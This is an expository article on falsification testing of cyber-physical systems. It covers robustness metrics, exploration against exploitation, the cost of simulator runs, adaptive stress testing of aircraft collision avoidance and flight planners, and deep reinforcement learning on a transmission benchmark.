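# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement-learning falsification, and the cost of simulator runs

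## Searching for failures in simulation, and what each run costs

Falsification is a way of testing software-controlled machines, such as cars, aircraft and satellites. Engineers write down a requirement, called the specification, and search in simulation for circumstances that make the machine break it. One such set of circumstances is enough to show that the requirement does not hold. If the search finds none, the machine may be safe, or the search may have been too short.

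For a car that brakes by itself when someone steps into the road, the requirement might be that it never comes within a metre of a pedestrian while moving. A tester can vary the car's speed, its distance when the pedestrian steps out, and the pedestrian's walking speed. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested a real driving program on this scenario with only those three inputs. Many combinations are harmless, but some lead to failures, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

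The braking software in this example is the system under test. A disturbance is anything in the system's surroundings that the tester may set. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as typical cases. The adversary is the algorithm that picks disturbances to cause a failure. An episode is one simulation from start to end, and the adversary's budget is the number of episodes it may use.

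The adversary usually treats the system as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with formal verification, which reasons about a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but often cannot handle large systems. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both approaches. Black-box search scales better, but it can learn about the system only by running the simulator. It therefore matters how the adversary divides its runs between trying new disturbances and refining the ones that already look dangerous, and whether this works better than drawing disturbances at random.

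### The search as a Markov decision process

A failure in a moving system usually takes a sequence of disturbances. If x = (x₁, …, x_T) is the sequence and f(x) is the run that the simulator produces from it, falsification means finding any x for which f(x) violates the specification. This is hard because there are so many sequences. With five possible disturbances at each of 20 time steps, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

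Reinforcement learning chooses disturbances one step at a time, whereas many optimisation methods choose the whole sequence before the run starts. This requires framing the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the braking example, the state is the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The action is the disturbance, such as the pedestrian's next step. The simulator then advances by one tick and returns a new state and a reward, a number that is higher the closer the run has come to failure. The episode ends at a failure or a time limit.

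Here the adversary learns, rather than the driving software, which stays fixed as part of the environment. The adversary learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to a disturbance. Standard algorithms tune the policy to maximise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A reinforcement-learning policy can react to what the car does, so it copes with randomness in the simulator. It also does not have to store a whole sequence of disturbances, which helps when episodes are long. Many of these algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and step forward. If the simulator hides its state, the policy can use the list of disturbances so far instead. However, Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sample inefficient, meaning that it needs many episodes to reach a stated goal such as the first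 failure, and that its training can be brittle.

### Robustness: scoring a run that did not fail

The adversary needs a graded score because a pass or fail result can't show which of two passing runs came closer to failing. For collisions, the obvious score is the miss distance, the gap at closest approach. For requirements that involve time, testers mostly use robustness, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies the specification (positive) or violates it (negative).

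Two rules cover most of what follows. If a condition must always hold during some window, its robustness is the smallest margin at any moment in the window. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness of the pair is the smaller of the two:

- ρ(always φ) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t) over all times t in the window
- ρ(φ and ψ) = min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. In one run, the throttle starts fully open and then closes. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the run passes with a robustness of +0.4, even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends. In another run, the throttle stays fully open, the speed peaks at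 120.2 and the robustness is −0.2, a violation. A pass/fail score would rate the first run the same as one in which the car never moved, which has a robustness of +120.

The "and" rule takes the smallest margin, which can mislead when signals have different scales. Suppose the engine must also stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute, and a run leaves margins of 20 in speed and 500 in engine revolutions. The robustness is 20, the smaller of the two. The engine is closer to its limit in relative terms (11% away, against 17% for the speed), yet a slight increase in its revolutions does not change the score. Corso and colleagues list differences of scale as a known difficulty with robustness. Rescaling the signals requires the range of each one, which the tester may not know.

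The robustness score can also stay constant while the inputs change. This happens with requirements about gears, because a gearbox moves in whole steps and the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. The adversary then can't tell from the score which inputs are closer to a failure, so it has to guess. On two requirements of this kind, the language-model adversary built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues failed in all ten attempts, with 100 simulations allowed per attempt.

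### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means running episodes with disturbances whose effect is still uncertain, while exploitation means running them with the disturbances that have scored best so far, or with small changes to those. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*. A purely explorative search draws each new test at random, regardless of earlier results, and a purely exploitative one, such as hill climbing, repeatedly makes slight changes to its current test. Hill climbing with random restarts mixes the two.

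In an invented example, the adversary can make the pedestrian either cross steadily or stop halfway and turn back. In ten episodes of steady crossing, the car passed at between 1.2 and 1.4 metres. In the single episode of turning back, it passed at 3 metres. An adversary that exploits will stay with steady crossing, which looks far more dangerous. Now suppose that steady crossing never brings the car closer than 1.2 metres, while turning back usually gives 3 metres but in one run out of 20 makes the braking software respond wrongly, so that the car passes within 1 metre, which counts as a failure. The exploiting adversary will never find a failure, however many episodes it runs. An adversary that runs 60 episodes of turning back will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, about 95%.

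Steady crossing has the higher average reward if reward is closeness to the pedestrian, so it is the better option by the usual standard of reinforcement learning. That standard suits a learner that will act thousands of times, but falsification needs only one failure. After N episodes with robustness ρ₁, …, ρ_N, the quantity to maximise is therefore the probability that min(ρ₁, …, ρ_N) < 0. A disturbance with a poor average and a wide spread can be more useful than one with a good average and no spread. Off-the-shelf learning algorithms still maximise the average unless someone changes them, so they can waste many simulator runs turning a policy that causes a failure now and then into one that causes one every time.

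However, *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that cyber-physical systems can behave differently across runs of the same input. A failure that appears once and does not reappear is hard to debug, so a few repeat runs are worthwhile in a noisy simulator.

Most algorithms have an explicit setting for the balance between exploration and exploitation. Simulated annealing moves through the space of disturbances by random steps. It always accepts a step that lowers the objective, such as robustness, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). With β = 1, it accepts a step that raises the objective by one unit 37% of the time. With β = 5, it does so less than 1% of the time, which is close to hill climbing. Other methods add an exploration bonus, which gives a disturbance a higher score the less often the search has tried it.

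### Which failure, and how many

How much exploration is right depends on what the tester wants to come away with.

If the goal is to find the first failure, the search can stop as soon as robustness goes negative. A good strategy is to explore until some disturbance starts to lower robustness, and then exploit that disturbance heavily. The main risk is exploiting it too early, as with the steadily crossing pedestrian.

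Sometimes finding just any failure is not very useful. For example, a simulated pedestrian who sprints backwards into a car may cause a crash that teaches testers little. Testers then look for the most likely failure, which requires a probability model p(x) of how disturbances occur in the real world. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a talk that draws on the textbook, uses the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors misleads the controller that should keep them apart. If each error has probability 1 in 100 and the errors are independent, a collision that needs five errors has probability 10⁻¹⁰, while one that needs two has probability 10⁻⁴ and is a million times more likely. An adversary that finds the five-error collision first should therefore keep searching. The objective that Corso and colleagues give for this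 goal is to reduce the cost function while a run passes and to raise p(x) once it fails. Much of the budget then goes on refining known failures, with some exploration in case a likelier, unrelated one exists.

A third kind of tester wants to learn how many different ways the system can fail. Exploitation hinders this, because small changes to a known failure mostly produce the same failure again. In the emergency-braking scenario, Sorokin and colleagues grouped failures into clusters of similar behaviour and compared several searches. One that used a learned model to skip some simulator runs found 164 failures per search on average but reached only 11% of the clusters. A search that simulated everything found 76 failures and reached 60% of the clusters.

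The third task in the survey is instead to estimate the probability that the system fails. This also requires finding many failures and recording how likely each one was. Random sampling from the real-world model p(x) gives the estimate directly, if one can run enough simulations.

### What random sampling costs

Uniform random sampling, which draws disturbances with no learning whatever, is the baseline that every adversary has to beat. Its cost is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that a random episode ends in failure. The average wait for the first failure is 1/p episodes. The probability of at least one failure in N episodes is

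1 − (1 − p)^N,

and to make that 95% one needs N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 random runs takes an average of 10,000 runs to find, but the number varies widely between searches. Half of all searches succeed within 6,932 runs, but 37% have still found no failure after 10,000. A 95% chance of success requires 29,956 runs.

How long 29,956 runs take depends on the simulator. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, Sayom and Garcia (2025) needed just over 24 seconds for one full simulation of a drone whose emergency parachute failed to open. The driving tests in *SimFusion* averaged about 30 seconds each for emergency braking and 320 seconds for a motorway lane change, in two different high-fidelity simulators (ones that closely match the real system). *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for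 Simulink Models* (2019) reports an average of 101 seconds for an autopilot model. Menghi and colleagues needed around 84 minutes per run to simulate 24 hours of a satellite's operation. Two hours is a plausible round figure for an even heavier simulation, since *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that a single system-level test can take from minutes to hours.

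| Simulation | Time per run | 29,956 runs, one after another | Source for the run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with parachute | 24 seconds | 8.3 days | Sayom and Garcia |
| Car, emergency braking | 30 seconds | 10.4 days | Sorokin and colleagues |
| Autopilot | 101 seconds | 35 days | *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models* |
| Car, lane change | 320 seconds | 111 days | Sorokin and colleagues |
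| Satellite | 84 minutes | 4.8 years | Menghi and colleagues |
| Heavier model | 2 hours | 6.8 years | round figure |

Random search should take about nine days for the drone, which seems too short a wait to justify building a learning adversary. For the satellite, random sampling is impractical on a single machine, but a method that needs only a few hundred runs would make testing possible.

Random sampling gives the tester an upper limit on the failure probability, which an adversary does not. Suppose all 29,956 randomly sampled runs pass. If the true failure probability were 1 in 10,000 or more, there would have been at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound in the survey, would require about 184 million runs for the same assurance, so the direct calculation needs far fewer runs when there are no failures. An adversary that finds nothing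 in 29,956 runs doesn't support the same limit, because it selects disturbances by its own rule and may have mostly tried ones far from any failure.

### Costs that the run count leaves out

Counting episodes is the convention in this field. The yearly falsification competition compares tools by the number of simulations they need and ignores clock time, since the entrants all use different machines. As a measure of sample efficiency that is fair. As a measure of cost it is incomplete. A fuller account would be

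total time = training + N × (simulation time + search time per episode).

The search itself can take a lot of computation. The adversary of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues uses a language model to propose each new input. On the gearbox benchmark, one iteration took 81.8 seconds on average with the strongest model they tried and 4.4 seconds with a small open model. One of their requirements is that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays at or below 35 for the first four seconds. The strongest model found a violation after 3.3 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 74.4, about 23 times as many. But 3.3 iterations at 81.8 seconds take about four and a half minutes, so if one simulation takes less than roughly four seconds, random sampling finds a violation sooner, and it avoids the model provider's fees. For the satellite, 82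 seconds of extra computation per run would be negligible next to the simulation time.

Training time is also easy to overlook, and training often consists of simulator runs itself. Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a fast simulator or a faithful one should run each test. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours. Excluding that time, their method needed 44 seconds per failure in the braking scenario. Spreading the time over six searches raised the figure to 62 seconds, and a single search would have raised it to about 152. Searching with the faithful simulator alone, which required no training, took about 142 seconds per failure. The learned method is therefore clearly faster over repeated searches but slightly slower for a single one. It probably suits regression testing, where the same car is tested with new software every week, provided that the model remains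 accurate after each update.

Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost of machine time. The experiments in *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) ran each simulation on its own rented cloud machine and used nearly 180 machine-days of computation in total. A hundred machines would cut the satellite's 4.8 years to about 17 days, but the total machine time to be paid for would still be 4.8 years.

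Parallelism also helps random sampling more than it helps a learning adversary. Random episodes do not depend on one another, so they can all run at once. A learning adversary needs the result of one episode, or one batch, before it can choose the next. An adversary that found the satellite's failure in 1,000 runs, strictly one after another, would take 58 days. Random sampling on a hundred machines would finish in 17 days but use thirty times as much machine time.

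## Aircraft collision avoidance: tree search with an exploration bonus

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby traffic and instructs the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has done this since 1993. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a successor, ACAS X. During development, the team wanted to know how two aircraft that both carried ACAS X could still have a near mid-air collision, in which they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

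Random sampling finds near collisions slowly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites tests on nearly six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near collision with ACAS X in use was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, a tester must simulate about 5,700 random encounters on average to find one near collision, and that near collision may depend on flying that no real pilot would do. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X with adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

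The simulator puts two aircraft on course for a conflict and runs for at most 50 steps of one second each. The starting positions, speeds and headings come from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from US radar data, and they stay the same throughout a search. The disturbances are the pilots' commands to turn, climb, descend or change speed. The simulated pilot always obeys instructions from ACAS X, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. During the first delay, the adversary has full control of the aircraft. Afterwards, it controls only the turns and the speed.

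### The reward before and after a failure

The reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s according to the airspace model
- at the end of a run without a near collision, −d, where d is the miss distance between the aircraft
- at the end of a run with a near collision, a constant R_E, which is zero or positive

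Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an adversary that maximizes its total reward also finds the most likely path. The discount factor is 1. A smaller one would reduce the penalty for an unlikely manoeuvre the later it came.

Until the search finds a failure, the miss distance almost entirely determines which runs it favors. The aircraft typically miss each other by hundreds or thousands of feet, while the log-likelihoods are much smaller in magnitude. Lee and colleagues found one near collision with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is only −39.8. If d is in feet, as their plots suggest, then passing one foot closer raises the score as much as making the whole run 2.7 times likelier. So if the aircraft pass 100 feet closer in one run than in another, the closer run will almost always score higher, even if it is much less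 likely.

After a failure, the −d term drops out and every near collision earns the same R_E, whether the aircraft barely cross the 500-foot limit or hit each other. Only a higher likelihood can then increase the reward. Another near collision in the study has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, with a logarithm of −37.3, so its reward is 2.5 points higher than the first one's.

The first general version of the method, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015), gave a reward of minus infinity to any run that ended without a failure. With that reward, the adversary has no guidance until it happens to find a failure. Adding a miss distance was therefore useful, and the paper already did so for aircraft.

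### Replaying a simulator that hides its state

Monte Carlo tree search, the learning algorithm in this study, became famous for playing Go. It builds a tree of positions and the moves tried from each one, and it repeatedly returns to promising positions to try other moves. This is easy in Go because the program can set up any board. But the FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with an internal memory that nobody outside can read or set. Two encounters may look identical from outside while the program's memory differs, so putting the aircraft back where they were at second 12 doesn't restore the full situation.

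The solution is to let the adversary choose a random seed at each step, and the simulator uses that seed to draw both pilots' commands from the airspace model. A seed initialises a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. Everything else in the simulator is deterministic, so the list of seeds so far determines the current situation, including the hidden memory. To return to second 12, the algorithm resets the simulator and feeds it the same 12 seeds.

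Each iteration of the search therefore simulates a whole episode. A simulator that could save and restore its state would skip the replayed part. The benefit would depend on the depth of the tree, because the steps beyond it are new and would still have to be simulated.

Neighboring seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated commands, so the adversary can't make a dangerous turn slightly sharper, as hill climbing would. It can only exploit a good beginning by keeping the first few seeds and drawing different ones for the rest. Seeds drawn uniformly give commands that follow the airspace model, so even the random parts of a run are plausible under that model.

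### One iteration, step by step

1. Reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree, which stands for the beginning of the encounter.
2. At a position that is already in the tree, decide whether to try a new seed. The rule, called progressive widening, allows a new one if the number of seeds tried here is below k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to this position and k and α are settings.
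3. If the rule doesn't allow a new seed, select the existing seed with the highest score, Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the average return of the runs that used this seed here, n is the number of those runs, and c is a constant. The second term is the exploration bonus.
4. Advance the simulator by one second with the chosen seed, and repeat from step 2 until the run reaches a position that the tree does not contain. Add that position to the tree. This is the expansion.
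5. From there, draw seeds uniformly at random until the episode ends. This is the rollout.
6. Add up the rewards and update n and Q for every seed used inside the tree.

The first four runs show how the tree grows with the study's settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. The first run creates the root and is entirely random. The second run tries a seed, A, and then continues at random. On the third run, the root has two visits and the limit is 0.5 × 2^0.85 = 0.9. The root already has one seed, which is above the limit, so the algorithm must use A again and adds a second step beneath it. On the fourth run, the limit rises to 1.27, so the algorithm tries a new seed, B.

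Using A again repeats only the first second of the earlier episode, and the rest is new. Q therefore measures how dangerous an opening is on average over different continuations.

The previous section's objection to averages applies here. An opening that usually leads nowhere but occasionally to a near collision has a poor Q, so the selection rule will rarely select it. Lee and colleagues partly address this by recording the best run seen so far and returning it at the end, so the search keeps a near collision found in a random rollout, whatever the averages. But the record does not change which openings the algorithm selects next.

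### The exploration bonus in numbers

The study used c = 100. Suppose a position has been visited 100 times. Seed A has an average return of −500 after 60 tries, and seed B has an average of −600.

| Seed | Q | Times tried | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −500 | 60 | 27.7 | −472.3 |
| B, after five tries | −600 | 5 | 96.0 | −504.0 |
| B, after one try | −600 | 1 | 214.6 | −385.4 |

B ranks well ahead of A after a single try, because one unlucky continuation is weak evidence, but behind A after five tries, because five runs averaging −600 are decent evidence that B is the worse opening. If its average stayed at −600, B would get two more tries after the first and then drop behind A. If B still had only three tries when the position reached 1,000 visits, 900 of them through A, its bonus would have grown to 152 and B would be ahead again.

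The constant c is in the same units as the return, so its size should be judged against the differences between returns. A value of 100 looks reasonable while those differences are in the hundreds of feet. Once two openings both lead reliably to near collisions, they may differ by only a few points of log-likelihood, like the 2.5 points between the two examples above, while even a seed with 60 tries has a bonus of 28. The selection rule then barely favors more likely failures over less likely ones, and improvement probably comes mostly from trying many variations and keeping the best.

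### How often the search retries anything

The supply of seeds is practically unlimited, so without progressive widening every visit could go to a new seed and the algorithm would never return to an old one, which would amount to random sampling. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the root is limited to about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, which gives each seed an average of 4 and about 6 tries, respectively. Roughly one visit in five goes to a new seed after 100 visits, and one in seven after 2,000.

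The number of visits shrinks quickly further down the tree. An average seed at the root is tried six times, which allows two seeds at the position below it, with two or three tries each. One step further down, there is usually a single seed. An average branch therefore ends after three or four seconds of a 50-second encounter, and the rest of the encounter is random.

If all branches were like this, the method should barely outperform random sampling. Its advantage must come from the few branches that the selection rule visits far more often than average, where the tree can grow much deeper. A drawing in the 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. It shows one search tree after 1,000 iterations, which is broad with a few deep branches.

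### Near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 iterations each, or 200,000 episodes in total. The search found a near collision in 18 of the encounters.

Several of these near collisions depended on timing. In one case, ACAS X told the first pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The first aircraft was then below the other and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the reaction delay made the reversal too late, and the near collision happened 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, a pilot flew hard against the instruction during the delay, or suddenly accelerated vertically towards an aircraft that was about to pass.

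Many of these failures are still far-fetched, although the reward favours likely ones. Pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first instruction, which makes them less likely to swerve into another aircraft. The simulator leaves this alert out, so Lee and colleagues think that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model. The reward measures likelihood under the model p(x | s), so if the model is wrong about how pilots behave, the search will use its runs to refine failures that aren't the most likely in reality.

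A separate experiment with three aircraft produced a failure of more practical interest. The search ran 1,000 iterations per encounter and found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, each aircraft received contradictory coordination messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to fly at the same climb rate, which kept them at the same height as they converged. The developers already knew of this weakness, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and were working on it.

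Lee and colleagues also adapted the reward to look for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't. Two simulators, one for each system, run side by side on the same seeds. The adversary gains reward for a near collision in the first and loses reward for one in the second. They ran one search in each direction, each over 2,700 encounters with 3,000 iterations per encounter. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 10 encounters, and TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 22. ACAS X also did better in the large random studies, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions. The two searches together took 16.2 million iterations, or 32.4 million simulations, so adaptive stress testing can require many simulator runs.

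### Was it better than random sampling?

The study compares tree search with direct Monte Carlo sampling, which draws every seed at random. Each method had the same computing time per encounter, rather than the same number of episodes, because maintaining the tree takes time. In the journal version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, tree search found near collisions in roughly 15 of the 100 encounters at the largest budget, about 2,500 seconds. Monte Carlo found none at any budget. Monte Carlo has less to compute per episode, so it presumably ran at least as many episodes as tree search. Tree search should therefore keep its advantage when both methods run the same number of episodes.

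However, both methods used the same 100 fixed starting situations, whereas a tester who samples at random would normally draw a new one for each run. At the large study's rate of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, 200,000 fresh encounters would contain about 35 near collisions, more than the 18 encounters in which tree search found one. This comparison is rough because the large study tested a later prototype and its encounters may not match those in this simulator. Still, it suggests that Monte Carlo from a fixed start is a weak baseline, and that a baseline with fresh starts would have been worth running.

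The fresh-start sampler would find which encounters are dangerous, while tree search takes one encounter and finds a plausible way for it to go wrong, which helps an engineer understand the cause. The choice between them depends on whether the tester needs to find a failure or explain one.

The other 82 encounters are harder to interpret. The search always returns its best run, even if that run contains no near collision. Lee and colleagues point out that there may then be no near collision to find, or the algorithm may have missed it. As with any adversary, a search that finds no near collision also puts no upper limit on the failure probability, whereas 2,000 passing runs sampled at random would put it below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The best run's return does give some indication of how close the search came. Averaged over all 100 encounters, it was still around −1,400 at the largest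 time budgets, so in many of the unsuccessful searches the aircraft probably never got near each other.

### A flight planner that gives one result per run

ACAS X reacts every second, and the adversary can respond to what it does, but some software takes all its inputs at once. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested one such program, a trajectory predictor under development for commercial aircraft. It takes a flight plan, which lists waypoints and the wind at each, and calculates the path the aircraft will fly.

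The path consists of straight lines and arcs. The length the program gives for an arc should equal the arc's angle times its radius, and a difference of more than 10 feet counts as a failure. The miss distance is d = 100 × ln(10 / largest difference in feet). It is positive for a pass, zero at exactly 10 feet and negative for a failure. A difference of 1 foot gives d = 230, and one of 1,000 feet gives d = −461.

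Moss and colleagues treated each of 12 waypoints as one step of the search, with a seed that sets its direction and distance from the previous waypoint and the wind. They could have run the predictor on every partial plan, but each run is expensive. Instead they ran it once, on the finished plan. All rewards before that point are zero:

- for a pass, the reward at the end is log p − d
- for a failure, it is 100 × (log p − d)

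The factor of 100 can make a mild failure score much worse than a pass. For example, suppose a plan has log p = −300, which is within the range that the study shows for failures. If it passes with d = 400, its reward is −700. If it fails with a difference of 20 feet, then d = −69 and log p − d = −231, which the factor turns into about −23,100. The reward for this plan becomes positive only when the difference exceeds about 200 feet, and then it rises steeply, so that a difference of 1,000 feet gives about +16,000. The reward works here because most of the failures Moss and colleagues found were enormous, but they warn that it may not suit other problems.

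They also changed the rollout so that, halfway through the plan, it inserts the best seed found so far instead of a random one. The paper describes this as encouraging exploration of promising actions, while the thesis version, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021), calls it exploiting the best action. The second description fits better because, in this simulator, a seed produces the same waypoint relative to the previous one wherever it occurs in the plan. A seed that causes trouble in one place therefore has a good chance of causing it in another.

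All the methods had a budget of 5,000 episodes. Random sampling drew waypoints from the same probability model as tree search. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of plans, keeps the best ones, fits its sampling distribution to them and repeats. Another baseline sampled real routes from a navigational database, which developers normally use to look for such failures.

| Method | Failures | First failure at episode | Average d |
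|---|---|---|---|
| Real routes, sampled at random | 0 | none | 560 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 | 407 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 626 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | −923 |

Tree search made the predictor fail in 88% of its episodes, compared with 0.1% for random sampling. Most of this difference comes from tree search exploiting failures it had already found. For roughly the first 500 episodes, it behaved much like random sampling, partly because the widening settings, k = 10 and α = 0.3, allow a new seed on nearly all of the first 28 visits to any position. It then concentrated on the failures it had found. With c = 10, the exploration bonus at the root never exceeds about 29 points in 5,000 episodes, while a severe failure earns tens of thousands, so the bonus had almost no influence after the first few severe failures.

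The first-failure column can't show whether tree search reaches a first failure sooner, because Moss and colleagues ran each method from only one initial seed. Random sampling made the predictor fail once per 1,000 episodes, so its average wait should be about 1,000 episodes. A first failure by episode 128 was lucky, with a 12% chance. Random sampling would also have found a failure by episode 61 about 6% of the time.

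The cross-entropy method is an example of exploiting too early. It started from a distribution with waypoints close together, which its users expected to cause failures, and then settled into a local minimum. Its average miss distance was worse than random sampling's, although it found more failures.

For a developer who only wants to know whether the predictor has a bug, 5,000 random runs would have been enough. The worst failure from random sampling had d = −1,128, a discrepancy of about 150 miles in arc length, compared with about 183 miles for the worst from tree search. By the study's own measure, the tree-search failures were about 13 times as likely as the random ones, but the random average rests on only five failures. The printed formula for this measure divides one log-likelihood by another, which can't produce the value of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ given for the cross-entropy method, so the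 figures are presumably ratios of the likelihoods themselves.

Many of the 4,394 failing plans differ only slightly, and many contain two identical waypoints in a row, so the number of failures is not a count of distinct bugs. Some failing plans that only tree search found have waypoints that are close together but not identical. In one of these, two waypoints were 486 feet apart and the predicted arc ran three nautical miles past its proper end. Moss adds that duplicate waypoints cause a failure only in some cases, depending on the waypoints around them. None of the 5,000 samples from real routes failed, so it is unclear how often an airline would meet the problem. To find out, the engineers would have to run the failing plans through a simulation of the complete flight management system.

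## An automatic transmission: deep reinforcement learning guided by robustness

In the aircraft study, results from one random seed gave the tree search no information about any other seed. When the disturbances are ordinary numbers, such as how far a driver presses a pedal, and the simulator's state is visible, a neural network can generalize from one situation to similar ones. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this reduces the number of simulator runs.

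The system under test is a car with an automatic transmission, a widely used benchmark model from the software company MathWorks. The adversary controls the throttle and the brake, and may press both at once. The simulator returns the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear, from first to fourth. Differential equations describe the engine and the car's motion, while the shift logic switches between discrete gears.

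### Choosing inputs while the car is driving

One episode works as follows:

1. The simulator starts the car from its initial state.
2. The learner receives the current outputs and chooses a throttle and a brake position.
3. The simulator holds those positions for a fixed step of 1, 5 or 10 seconds and returns the new outputs.
4. A monitor computes the robustness at that moment and turns it into a reward, from which the learner updates its network.
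5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the time limit. If the run violates the requirement, the search stops. Otherwise the learner discards the inputs, keeps its network and starts again.

Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, the two baselines in the study, choose the whole input signal before the run starts. For a 30-second run with new pedal positions every second, they choose 60 numbers and get back one score. A poor score doesn't show which numbers to change. The learner gets 30 rewards from a run of the same length, each attached to a particular speed, engine speed and gear. Over 200 runs, that is 6,000 rewards instead of 200 scores. What it learns about accelerating in third gear at second 5 also applies at second 20.

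The car always starts in the same state and the simulator has no randomness, so a fixed list of pedal positions can produce any run that a reactive policy can. Choosing inputs during the run helps only if it makes learning faster.

### A reward at every step

For a requirement that must always hold, robustness is a minimum over time, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Akazaki and colleagues connect the two with a standard approximation of the minimum:

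min(ρ₁, …, ρₙ) ≈ −ln(e^(−ρ₁) + … + e^(−ρₙ))

Making the minimum small then amounts to making the sum inside the logarithm large. So the reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness at that moment, and the discount factor is 1. Subtracting 1 only lowers every episode's total by the same amount, because all episodes have the same number of steps.

For a speed limit of 160, the formula gives these rewards:

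| Speed | Robustness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 50 | −1.000 |
| 155 | 5 | −0.993 |
| 159 | 1 | −0.632 |
| 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 161 | −1 | +1.718 |

Accelerating from 110 to 155 adds less than 0.01 to the reward, while the last unit before the limit adds 0.63. This shifts the learner's effort towards near-violations. Suppose one four-step run has margins of 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another has 20, 20, 20 and 1. If the reward were −ρ, the first run would score higher, with −20 against −61. With the exponential reward, the second run scores higher, with −3.63 against −3.97, as it should, because it came closer to a failure.

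However, the reward is almost flat far from the limit. A learner whose car never gets above 110 gets almost no guidance from it, and has to explore until it comes near the limit.

The approximation can also be off by as much as the logarithm of the number of steps. A ten-step run that stays exactly 1 below the limit gets an approximate minimum of 1 − ln 10 = −1.3, as if it had broken the limit. It therefore gets a higher reward than a run that exceeds the limit by 0.2 for one step and is far below it otherwise. This pushes the learner towards the first run, although only the second would end the search successfully.

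Some requirements concern future behavior, for example that the car must not exceed a certain speed during the next ten seconds. The monitor can score a given moment only after that window has passed, so the reward arrives late and the learner has to work out which of its past inputs produced it.

### How the two learners explore

Akazaki and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One of them, double deep Q-learning, estimates Q(s, u), the total reward to expect after choosing pedal positions u in state s, and picks the u with the highest estimate. "Double" refers to a second network, which evaluates the choice and so reduces overestimates. Always picking the highest estimate is pure exploitation, and without randomness in the simulator it would produce the same run until the network changed. Exploration has to come from replacing some of the chosen actions with random ones or adding noise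 to them. Akazaki and colleagues kept the default settings of their software library, ChainerRL, and don't report how much randomness these add.

Yamagata, Liu and colleagues extended the study in a 2020 journal version with the same title, which describes both learners in more detail. Their Q-learner's estimate forms a single smooth hill over throttle and brake, which makes the peak easy to compute. But one hill can't represent two good options that lie far apart, such as flooring the throttle and releasing it. If more throttle has led to higher rewards so far, the peak moves to the full-throttle end of the range, and with moderate noise the learner then tries only positions near that end.

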